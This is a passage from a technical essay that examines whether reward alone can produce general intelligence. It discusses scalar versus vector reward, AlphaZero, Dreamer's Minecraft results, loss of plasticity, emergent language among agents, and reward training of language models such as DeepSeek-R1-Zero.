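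Some attitudes to risk fit this construction too. A final reward equal to the square root of the total makes an agent cautious, so Silver and colleagues were right that scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. But it cannot represent the preferences in the Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together these choices violate the independence axiom, so no utility function fits both.

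The robot's best policy also depends on whether the designer averages over episodes before or after taking the minimum of food and water. Let F and W be the totals of food and water in an episode, and let E mean the expected value. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the food policy and the water policy. Its expected totals are (5, 5), so min(E[F], E[W]) is 5, and the coin toss beats the balanced policy by this measure. But E[min(F, W)] is 0, because every episode ends with none of one resource. A robot that dies in any episode without water needs E[min(F, W)], while min(E[F], E[W]) better suits a robot that stocks a warehouse over hundreds of episodes.

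No scalar reward can express min(E[F], E[W]), no matter what the robot remembers. The food policy and the water policy are each worth 0 by this measure, so independence implies that a mixture of them is also worth 0, but the mixture is worth 5. In practice, the warehouse designer can solve this by treating the hundreds of episodes as one long episode and giving a reward at the end equal to the smaller of the actual totals.

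### The case for vector reward

Vamplew and colleagues use weighted sums and lexicographic preferences to argue that scalar reward is too limited. A weighted sum can never favour certain compromises, such as the balanced policy, and no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities. They argue that an agent with vector reward can optimise whatever measure of usefulness its designer wants. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports them by proving that every set of deterministic policies has a vector reward that characterises it. In the two rooms, for example, one number can count red presses and another blue presses, and the designer can accept any policy that scores at least 1 on both. The reward then needs no memory. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires giving up at least one of their five conditions.

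Silver and colleagues had already said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised case, which a solution to the general problem would cover. Vamplew and colleagues answer that scalar reward is the special case, because it is a vector with only one component. That is true of the signal, but an agent that receives a vector must still rank the possible results before it can act. If its ranking meets the four classical conditions, a scalar reward exists, though it may require memory. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours separate objectives overall, but it concedes that a fixed formula can combine an animal's drives into one number, and that the state can include anything that changes their relative importance.

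Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument about learning. Suppose one policy yields 10 units of food and no water, and another yields 10 units of water and no food. If food has weight 0.9 and water 0.1, the food policy scores 9 and the water policy 1. If the weights then swap, a learner that has stored separate forecasts for food and water can recalculate the scores as 1 and 9 and switch policies at once. A learner that has stored only the original scores will keep choosing the food policy until new experience changes its forecasts.

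If the scalar learner knows the weights, it can work out how much food and water a policy obtains once it has seen that policy's score under two different weightings. Vamplew and colleagues cite animal brains as further evidence for vector reward, but they also accept that an agent with scalar reward might build separate internal rewards for itself, as evolution did in animals. They think it is more practical for designers to supply the separate rewards. That may well be good engineering advice, but it is weaker than the claim that scalar reward is not enough.

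### Testing recovery from changed priorities

A fair experiment needs three learners with the same network size and the same amount of experience and tuning. All three know the current weights of the objectives. The scalar learner receives only the combined reward, while the vector learner receives a separate reward for each objective. The gauge learner receives the combined reward but can also see the amounts of food and water as ordinary observations. The gauge learner is needed to tell whether the vector learner benefits from having several rewards or merely from having more information.

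The experimenter trains all three learners under several sets of weights until their scores level off, then switches to weights they were not trained on. Recovery time is the number of steps a learner needs to reach, say, 95% of the best known score under the new weights. The experimenter should also record the reward lost during recovery and the score at which each learner levels off, over at least ten runs.

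If the vector learner recovers in 1,000 steps and the others need 50,000, Vamplew and colleagues have a good case that vector reward speeds up recovery. If the gauge learner recovers as fast as the vector learner, the extra information matters but does not have to arrive as reward, which the broad version of the learning claim allows. If all three eventually reach the same performance, the result concerns only sample efficiency.

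### Published results

None of the studies below makes exactly this comparison, but each covers part of it. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings of simulated robots with two or three objectives. They withheld 30% of the range of priorities, then tested the networks on it. Their main score, hypervolume, measures the range of outcomes that a network's behaviours can match or beat. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the trained network scored 5.70 before further training and 5.83 after 1,000 updates on the new priorities, while a new network scored 5.04 after the same 1,000 updates. On a one-legged robot, the figures were 1.95, 1.89 and 0.91, so the extra updates slightly lowered the trained network's score. The trained network adapted fast, but it had far more experience than the new one,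 and every network learned from vector rewards, so the study cannot show that a scalar learner would have been slower.

In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained on scalar reward with a version that receives vector reward and the current weights. They trained 30 agents per method on each of three games and tested the best ones under 30 sets of weights. The average weighted score in Tetris was 5.82 for the vector agent and 5.68 for the scalar agent, and in Snake it was 1.97 for the vector agent and 1.99 for the scalar agent. Both differences are tiny compared with the spread of the results. In a team battle game, the scalar agent scored well above the vector agent, at 2.31 against 1.69.

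The same study measured whether raising an objective's weight made the vector agent earn more of it. A rank correlation of 1 means it always did. The three objectives in Tetris had correlations of 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70, but one objective in Snake had −0.66, so giving it more weight tended to make the agent do worse on it. In a Tetris demonstration, the experimenters changed the weights halfway through a 1,000-step episode to reward only the rotation of pieces. The agent soon rotated pieces much more often, without retraining. The scalar agent could not have done this, because it had no access to the weights. The vector agent therefore had two advantages that an experimenter should test separately: it received a separate reward for each objective, and it had access to the weights.

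A learner can also adapt to an objective it was never separately rewarded for. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated hopping robot with two objectives, then added others, such as jump height, only at test time. The new method handled them without retraining, while the older method it builds on did not. This weakens the argument that a learner must receive each reward separately in advance.

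Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) came close to testing the gauge learner in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents moved around a grid to keep four internal needs near a target level of 5. One agent had a single network and a combined reward, and the other had a separate network and reward for each need. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters in total and could see all four levels. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the experimenters fixed one need at 20. In 50 runs of each agent, the one with separate rewards kept the other three needs steady, while the single-network agent lost control of them and showed no clear recovery.

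The formula for the combined reward may explain much of this difference. It adds the fourth powers of the four deviations, takes the square root, and rewards any decrease in the result. If the other needs are on target, bringing one need from 4 to 5 earns a reward of 1. If another need is stuck at 20, the same improvement earns about 0.002. The separate reward for that need is the same in both cases. A single network rewarded with the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

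The closest and oldest comparison comes from *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents to drive a mining cart that collects two kinds of ore while the importance of each ore and of fuel changes. The table shows how far the agents fell short of the best possible score per episode over the last 250,000 steps, so lower is better. Diverse memory means the agent kept a varied stock of old episodes to learn from.

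| Learner | Sudden changes | Sudden changes, diverse memory | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined forecast, knows the weights | 0.302 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| Separate forecasts, knows the weights, same training rule | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Separate forecasts, knows the weights, extra practice on current ones | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Separate forecasts, does not know the weights | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

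With the same training rule, separate forecasts reduced the shortfall by 28% to 60%. But an agent with separate forecasts and no access to the weights did only slightly better than the agent with one combined forecast. Even the agent with one forecast used the separate rewards to recalculate the value of old experience under new weights. A purely scalar learner could not do that and would probably have done worse. These results support the claim that keeping objectives separate speeds up adaptation, at least in a small simulated world.

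### What a failure of expression implies

Finding a goal that no scalar reward can express would not refute the learning claim, because that claim does not require the reward to express anything people care about. With a reward that only approximates its energy budget, the delivery robot could still learn to plan, navigate and save energy.

The failure would matter more if general intelligence required an agent to pursue any goal that people might set. Even then, a scalar reward could teach the agent to do this. A designer could reward the robot for each customer whose instructions it followed, including customers who set limits on average energy use. The robot would learn to stay within those limits because doing so earns reward, although its own preferences would still satisfy independence.

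A suitable reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn from it. The smaller-total reward stays at zero until the robot has found both food and water, so a robot that explores at random may go a long time without any reward, like the one in the long corridor. That would make learning slow, but it would count against the learning claim only if the robot could never perform as well as a vector learner, even with more training.

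## Training agents from nothing on reward alone

The most direct way to test the learning claim is to train a randomly initialized network in a rich environment, using reward and no human data, and measure how broad its competence becomes. Researchers have done much of this in games and with simulated robots, and have found that one learning method can master well over a hundred tasks without human examples. But each task needed its own trained network, so these results do not demonstrate a single agent with general abilities.

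### How to run the test

1. Choose a varied environment, agreed in advance, that demands the abilities of interest.
2. Set aside some goals, and some whole worlds, that the learner will not meet in training.
3. Write the input list, and choose all settings on other tasks.
4. Train about ten learners from different random parameters at each of several budgets.
5. Test the trained learners on the goals and worlds set aside.
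6. Remove one component at a time and repeat.

A test on unseen goals must give the agent some way to find out what the goal is. If the experimenter moves the toy robot's charger from square 5 to square 1 and freezes the robot's policy, the robot will keep walking right and score 0, however capable it is. The experimenter could instead show the agent its goal, for example as a picture of the object to fetch, or give it several attempts and let it remember which ones earned reward. If neither is possible, the experimenter can train the agent further and count how many fewer steps it needs than a new learner.

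Researchers also use the word "general" for both learning methods and agents. A learning method is general if the same code and settings produce a good agent in each of many environments. That is useful to engineers, but general intelligence in the 2021 paper's sense is a property of a single agent, so training a hundred specialists with the same method does not produce it.

### AlphaZero's input list

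AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is the best-known success of training from nothing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random parameters and played 44 million games of chess against itself. This took nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's AI chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. In 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also rediscovered the twelve openings that people play most often.

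A program can therefore become superhuman at chess without learning from human games. AlphaZero had other help, though, most of which Silver, Hubert and colleagues list under the heading "Domain Knowledge".

| Input | What AlphaZero received for chess | Does it change the parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1, 0 or +1 at the end of each game | Yes, through the forecast of the result |
| Human games | None | No |
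| Rules | Legal moves, what each move leads to, when the game ends and who has won | Indirectly, through the search |
| Search procedure | 800 simulations per move | Yes, through the move targets |
| Opponent | The latest version of itself | Yes, through the games they play |
| Format of positions and moves | 119 grids that describe the position, and 4,672 possible moves | No |
| Architecture | A network whose layers match the grid of the board | No |
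| Settings | Mostly those of an earlier Go program, plus a limit on game length and random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves | No |

Some of this help mattered little. When the experimenters replaced the grid of possible moves with a plain list, the agent trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same strength. The search matters much more because it provides most of the training signal.

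For each position, the network outputs a forecast v of the final result and a probability p<sub>a</sub> for each move a. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, π<sub>a</sub> is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Training pushes the forecast toward the result of the game, which is ordinary learning from reward, and pushes the move probabilities toward the search's visit shares.

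Suppose AlphaZero's network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search then runs 800 simulations, favouring moves that lead to promising positions, and visits the three moves 80, 640 and 80 times. Training pushes the network towards 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, even if AlphaZero loses the game. Over 80 moves, the network gets 80 sets of move probabilities from the search but only one win, draw or loss from the result, so the search clearly provides more information to learn from.

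A defender of the strict version could point out that AlphaZero's search has no independent standard for a good move. It relies on forecasts learned from reward and on the results of simulated games that reach an end. But the search also has to compute what each move leads to, and AlphaZero does that using rules that people wrote.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that was not given the rules. MuZero learns a model that predicts only what it needs for planning, which is reward, future reward and its own choice of action. It matched AlphaZero in all three board games. Because its model does not have to predict observations, MuZero fits the strict version better than AlphaZero does, although a strict reader could still object that it learns from a search.

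Neither result provides much evidence about breadth. AlphaZero shows that one method can master three board games in which both players see the whole position, but Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Dreamer's range and the Minecraft diamond

Dreamer, another DeepMind agent, handles a much wider range of tasks. It has three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each observation into a short code, predicts the next code and reward from earlier codes and actions, and reconstructs the observation from its code. The critic predicts future reward, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic train mainly on sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, so the agent gets a lot of training from each real step.

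In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, using the same settings for every task. The tasks included 57 Atari games, 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and other scenes, 20 simulated-robot tasks, and a set of small environments that test memory and exploration. Dreamer matched or beat specialised methods in nearly every group. On the three-dimensional tasks, it beat methods that used ten times as much data. But they trained a separate agent for each task, and they leave a single world model for all domains to future work.

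Their most famous result comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a newly generated world each time. To get a diamond, a player must first obtain eleven other items, starting with a log and ending with an iron pickaxe. All ten Dreamer agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while the three other algorithms compared found none. But Dreamer was far from reliable. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, that Dreamer found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. According to Scientific American (2025), Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert.

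Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer's diamond result as learning from scratch without human data or curricula. Dreamer saw no recordings of people, but it received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode, and people chose those items because they lead to a diamond. The input list rules out hand-set rewards for intermediate steps under both versions of the learning claim, so the result supports neither. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would be a much better test.

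Hafner and colleagues also simplified the controls. In the normal game, breaking a block can mean holding down a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent that picks at random among 25 actions has a chance of (1/25)<sup>400</sup>, or about 10<sup>−560</sup>, of holding the right one for 400 steps. The researchers therefore made blocks break within a few steps and provided ready-made actions for crafting. They argue that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That seems reasonable, and these changes weaken the result less than the milestones do.

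### What happens without reward gradients or reconstruction

Dreamer's other tasks do bear on the two versions, because most of them use the environment's own score. Hafner and colleagues also tested which signals Dreamer's world model depends on. During training, each prediction error produces a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce that error. Normally, errors in reconstructing observations and in predicting reward both shape the codes. In one ablation, the experimenters kept the reward and value prediction gradients from shaping the codes, and in another they did the same with the reconstruction gradients.

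Across 14 varied tasks, removing the reconstruction gradients hurt performance much more than removing the reward-prediction gradients. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer "rests predominantly on the unsupervised objective of its world model". Reward was still essential, since the actor and critic learned from it in both ablations. But Dreamer could learn to represent its world quite well without using reward to identify which parts mattered.

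This result supports the broad version. It is also evidence against the strict version, but not decisive, because Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer around reconstruction and tested it at fixed budgets. Removing reconstruction may only have slowed learning. To find out whether it also lowered the highest score the agent could reach, an experimenter would have to keep increasing the budget of the agent without reconstruction until its score stopped rising. That agent's world model is also still trained to predict its next code, so a test of the strict version would have to remove that objective too.

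MuZero's results give the strict version some support. Hafner and colleagues class MuZero among the methods that rely mainly on reward and value predictions. Dreamer scored higher on Atari overall with much less computing power, but the 2023 paper's scores for individual games are mixed. MuZero scored 56,835 in Alien to Dreamer's 10,977, and 201,154 in Beam Rider to Dreamer's 37,073. In Private Eye, where reward is rare, Dreamer scored 26,432 and MuZero only 100. A learner without reconstruction can evidently do very well when reward is frequent. *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a version of Dreamer that learns its world model without reconstruction, so other kinds of prediction may be able to replace reconstruction.

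The Dreamer ablations do not settle the argument between Sutton and LeCun. Dreamer fits LeCun's cake analogy rather well, but it also fits Sutton's view of world models. Their main disagreement is about human examples, which neither ablation used.

Dreamer is hard to compare with systems that learned from human examples. OpenAI's VPT learned Minecraft by imitating recorded players and then from reward. It used 720 graphics chips and Dreamer used one, each for nine days. But VPT's task was harder, because it had to craft by moving a mouse and break blocks at normal speed. A later agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds entirely from recorded play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it did much better than the version of VPT that also learned only from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to train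 one Dreamer agent from recordings and another from nothing, with the same game controls, until both stopped improving.

### What people bring to a new game

People learn new games much faster than agents that start from nothing, but people already have prior knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same underlying structure and reward. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

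| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Appearances mislead, so that spikes and enemies look like treats | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
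| Plain blocks sit among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues are gone | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped the players, but they gained most from two more basic assumptions, that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. In the version with no visual clues, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

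Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for agents at the time. The agent needed about 4 million actions to finish the smaller game, while people needed about 3,000. Hiding the meaning of objects, or hiding the objects among decoys, made no significant difference to the agent's performance, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every part of an image and so has some assumption of similarity built in.

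The speed at which people learn is therefore weak evidence against learning from reward. A fairer comparison would first give the agent experience comparable to a human childhood. But the experiment cannot show whether people inherit their assumptions or learn them. Dubey and colleagues cite studies of infants, who have a primitive notion of objects at two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. This order is consistent with both gradual learning and an inherited programme of development.

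To test whether reward can produce such assumptions, an experimenter could train an agent on hundreds of other games and then give it both the original game and the masked versions. If the agent had acquired assumptions like ours, it would learn the original quickly and the masked versions more slowly, as people do. If it learned every version equally slowly, it would have carried over little from its earlier training. Assumptions can also reduce the reward a player earns. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while an agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much.

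Progress on this kind of game has been uneven. Dubey and colleagues modelled their game on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards. In the 2023 results, Dreamer scored 1,852 on Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0, and a human player scored 4,753. On Pitfall, both agents scored 0 and the human scored 6,464. General methods that start from nothing still had trouble in games where people can use a little prior knowledge to work out where to look.

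### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The learning claim assumes that more experience helps, or at least does no harm. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks can instead lose their ability to learn. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO for 50 million steps. Its average score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode, although its body, environment and reward had not changed.

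Many of the network's units had stopped responding, others had become redundant, and its connection weights had grown steadily larger. The same thing happened in an experiment without any reward, in which a network learned to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. It reached up to 88% accuracy on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

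Dohare and colleagues tried several fixes. One, L2 regularisation, keeps weights small by pulling them towards zero at each step. Another, Shrink and Perturb, does the same and adds small random changes to the weights. Their own method, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units with new random ones. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, so they don't disturb what the network has already learned, and the method doesn't replace them until they have had time to become useful. In one experiment it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Combined with slight L2 regularisation, it kept the robot improving throughout the 50 million steps.

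The strict version should allow continual backpropagation, although taken literally it rules the method out, because replacing a unit is an update that does not come from reward. The new weights are random and, like a network's initial weights, carry no information about the task, so they belong with the architecture on the input list.

An experimenter who sees a score level off or fall should train a new network on the same task before concluding that reward has reached its limit. If the new network learns what the old one no longer can, the cause is the old network's reduced ability to learn, known as loss of plasticity. Researchers do not fully understand this problem. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) argues that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, but such networks can learn only linear relationships. The paper adds that little is known about what a network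 needs to keep its plasticity.

### A learning rule found by machine

Critics who favour built-in structure can point out that people designed the learning rule in all these agents. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* noted that when machines searched for learning rules with very little prior structure, the results had not beaten hand-made ones. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) then introduced DiscoRL, a machine-discovered rule that did beat them.

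A learning rule tells an agent how to change its policy and its predictions after each experience. Oh and colleagues replaced the usual equations with a second network, the meta-network, which starts with random parameters. A large population of agents learns in different environments using this rule. The system then works out how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts it to improve that performance, and repeats. The agents also make extra predictions with no preassigned meaning, and training the meta-network determines what they represent. Some came to predict large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

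Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It also trained new agents well in unfamiliar environments with very different observations and actions. A second version, Disco103, discovered on a wider set of environments, was stronger. The rule generally improved as they added more environments, more varied ones and more experience.

Reward can produce a better learning rule than many that experts designed, which weakens the argument that general competence needs hand-designed structure. The rule also fits the strict version of the claim that reward is enough, because it depends on the agents' rewards and predictions. But people chose the network architecture, the environments and the method for improving the meta-network. The input list for any agent that uses the rule should also include the whole population's experience, much as an animal's list should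 include evolution.

DiscoRL has not passed Alexander's test, which requires an agent to write programs for new agents. Its rule came from optimising a meta-network directly, and no agent had to understand what makes a good learner. The rule also describes only how to learn, so an agent trained with it still has to discover facts about the world for itself, such as that keys open doors.

### Language among agents trained on reward

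The views differ most over language. Silver and colleagues (2021) predict that agents will develop it in a rich enough world because communicating earns reward. People who think learning requires human examples would expect such agents to get no further than simple codes. Vamplew and colleagues accept that scalar reward is enough for basic language, so agents developing a simple code would not distinguish their view from Silver and colleagues'.

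The usual experiment is a guessing game. One agent sees an object and sends a message, another reads the message and picks an object, and both earn a reward of 1 if the choice is right. The messages mean nothing at first. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), summarising the field, reports that agents develop shared vocabularies that carry information useful for the task. Under suitable pressure, they also develop compositional codes, in which the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts. Researchers still debate how closely these codes resemble human language.

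A small calculation shows why the pressure matters. Suppose 100 objects combine ten colours and ten shapes, and each message consists of two symbols from an alphabet of ten. There are 100!, or about 10<sup>158</sup>, ways to give every object its own message, and all of them earn full reward. Only 2 × (10!)², or about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, of these codes always use one position in the message for colour and the other for shape. If the agents see every object in training, reward gives them no reason to prefer these codes to the rest.

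Suppose the agents never see a blue square in training. With a compositional code, they can name it at once by combining the symbols for blue and square, whereas with an arbitrary code they have to guess. Agents therefore need composition when the environment keeps producing new combinations, but not when it has a fixed list of objects. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* cites a finding that composition appears only when the learner's resources fall within a certain range. If messages can carry too little, there is no room for parts, and if the network has too much capacity, it can memorise a message for each object.

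The same paper describes agents that communicate over a noisy channel and repeat information in advance to protect it from errors. This fits Glukhov's prediction that optimisation can discover repetition, but does not test his claim about block codes.

A better test would put the agents in a world where they have to plan together, with changing partners and situations that never exactly repeat. The experimenter should first scramble the messages and check that reward falls, because agents may exchange signals that don't affect what they do. The experimenter should then test the agents on combinations withheld from training, and after that on requests about absent objects or future plans. The test should look for what language can do, such as expressing an unlimited number of new thoughts. It would be unfair to expect the agents to invent English, since nobody can learn a particular human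 language without contact with its speakers or their texts.

So far, agents trained on reward alone have developed vocabularies and some simple composition, which is much less than human language or what language models learn from text. This is weak evidence against the 2021 paper, because a guessing game with a fixed list of objects requires so little language. But supporters of the learning claim have not yet shown that reward alone can take agents beyond simple codes.

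### How the test can mislead

An environment can test only the abilities needed to succeed in it. AlphaZero never developed language, for example, but language would not have helped it win at chess. Narrow environments can also make an agent look more capable than it is, because it may succeed by memorising details that would be useless elsewhere. Averages across many tasks hide such weaknesses. Dreamer, for example, has a high overall Atari score despite scoring 0 on Pitfall. The experimenter should therefore publish every score and give the most weight to environments that the agent never saw in training.

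Simulators also contain a lot of human knowledge. Minecraft's designers wrote more than 350 crafting recipes, and Dreamer's observations included an exact count of every item it carried, so it did not have to recognise them by sight. The experimenter can measure the effect of such help by removing it one piece at a time. In Minecraft, the experimenter could hide the item counts, then restore the normal controls, and finally reward only the diamond. If the agent fails at the last stage, an automatically generated curriculum might still help it succeed without milestones chosen by humans.

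An agent may also fail because it trained too briefly or its network was too small. Dreamer's diamond rate was still rising when training stopped at 100 million steps, so 0.4% is not the highest rate it could reach. In other environments, versions of Dreamer with more parameters scored higher and needed less experience, and some companies now plan to train agents from experience on a far larger scale. But if the diamond rate were still near 0.4% after a billion steps, and new networks and other algorithms got stuck at the same point, the failure would begin to count against the learning claim.

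## Testing whether reward gives language models new abilities

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to solve mathematics, coding and logic problems by rewarding correct answers. During this training, it gave the model no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's answers also grew longer, and that it began to check its own steps and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so.

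DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, though some accounts describe this as learning to reason from nothing. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and could already produce plausible solutions for reward to reinforce. The reward stage used only 3.75% as much computing power as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

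DeepSeek-R1-Zero's input list therefore violates both versions of the learning claim. It still matters to both sides whether reward creates new abilities in such a model or only makes it use the ones from pretraining more often. If reward creates new abilities, pretraining may be only a head start; otherwise, human data limits what this kind of system can do.

### Counting successes over many attempts

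The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With p = 0.01, the chance is 1% in one attempt and 72% in 128. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt may therefore already be able to find the solution.

Reward training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@128 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 96% to 50%. The trained model is more useful to anyone who takes only one attempt per problem, but it can solve fewer problems.

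Guessing can distort the measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. The experimenter should check the reasoning as well as the answer, or use coding problems, where each solution has to pass a set of tests.

A language model also gives almost any text a nonzero probability, so in a literal sense reward can only make a solution more frequent. A useful test would check whether the model could have found the solution in a practical number of attempts before reward training.

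### How reward changes a language model

In training on verifiable rewards, the model writes out a solution and a program checks it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code on tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also rewarded its model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each answer i then gets an advantage

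A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. The group's mean does the same job as the forecast in the toy robot's reward prediction error, so GRPO needs no separate value function.

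Two safeguards keep the changes small. Let ρ be the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, so making a good answer much more probable in one update brings no extra benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with a new one every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over its 10,400 training steps.

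If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce a correct answer in only 1.6% of its groups of 16. This is similar to the toy robot's problem in the long corridor, and it is the main reason to suspect that pretraining limits what reward can teach.

Rejection fine-tuning is a good control. The model again writes several answers to each question, but the experimenter discards the wrong ones and trains the model to predict the correct ones. Both methods use the same questions and reward, so comparing them shows whether learning from wrong answers also helps. If rejection fine-tuning does equally well, the model needs only to imitate its own correct answers.

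### Evidence that reward only sharpens existing abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions further trained on verifiable rewards, using mathematics, coding and problems with images. The reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each (pass@128). In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

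Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound. The pattern was the same in coding. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the reward-trained model could. It assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions too, though this was checked on only two problems.

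Some of the narrowing comes from a loss of variety, since reward training makes a model's answers more alike. Making the trained model sample more randomly helped a little, but it still fell short of the base model. Switching between six reinforcement-learning algorithms made little difference. Distillation, in which a small model learns to copy solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of solvable problems. This supports the view that learners need examples, because the examples added something that reward had not.

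These results are good evidence about the methods of early 2025 but weaker evidence about reward in general, because the runs were fairly short and mostly used kinds of problem that are common on the web. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

### Longer training and new combinations

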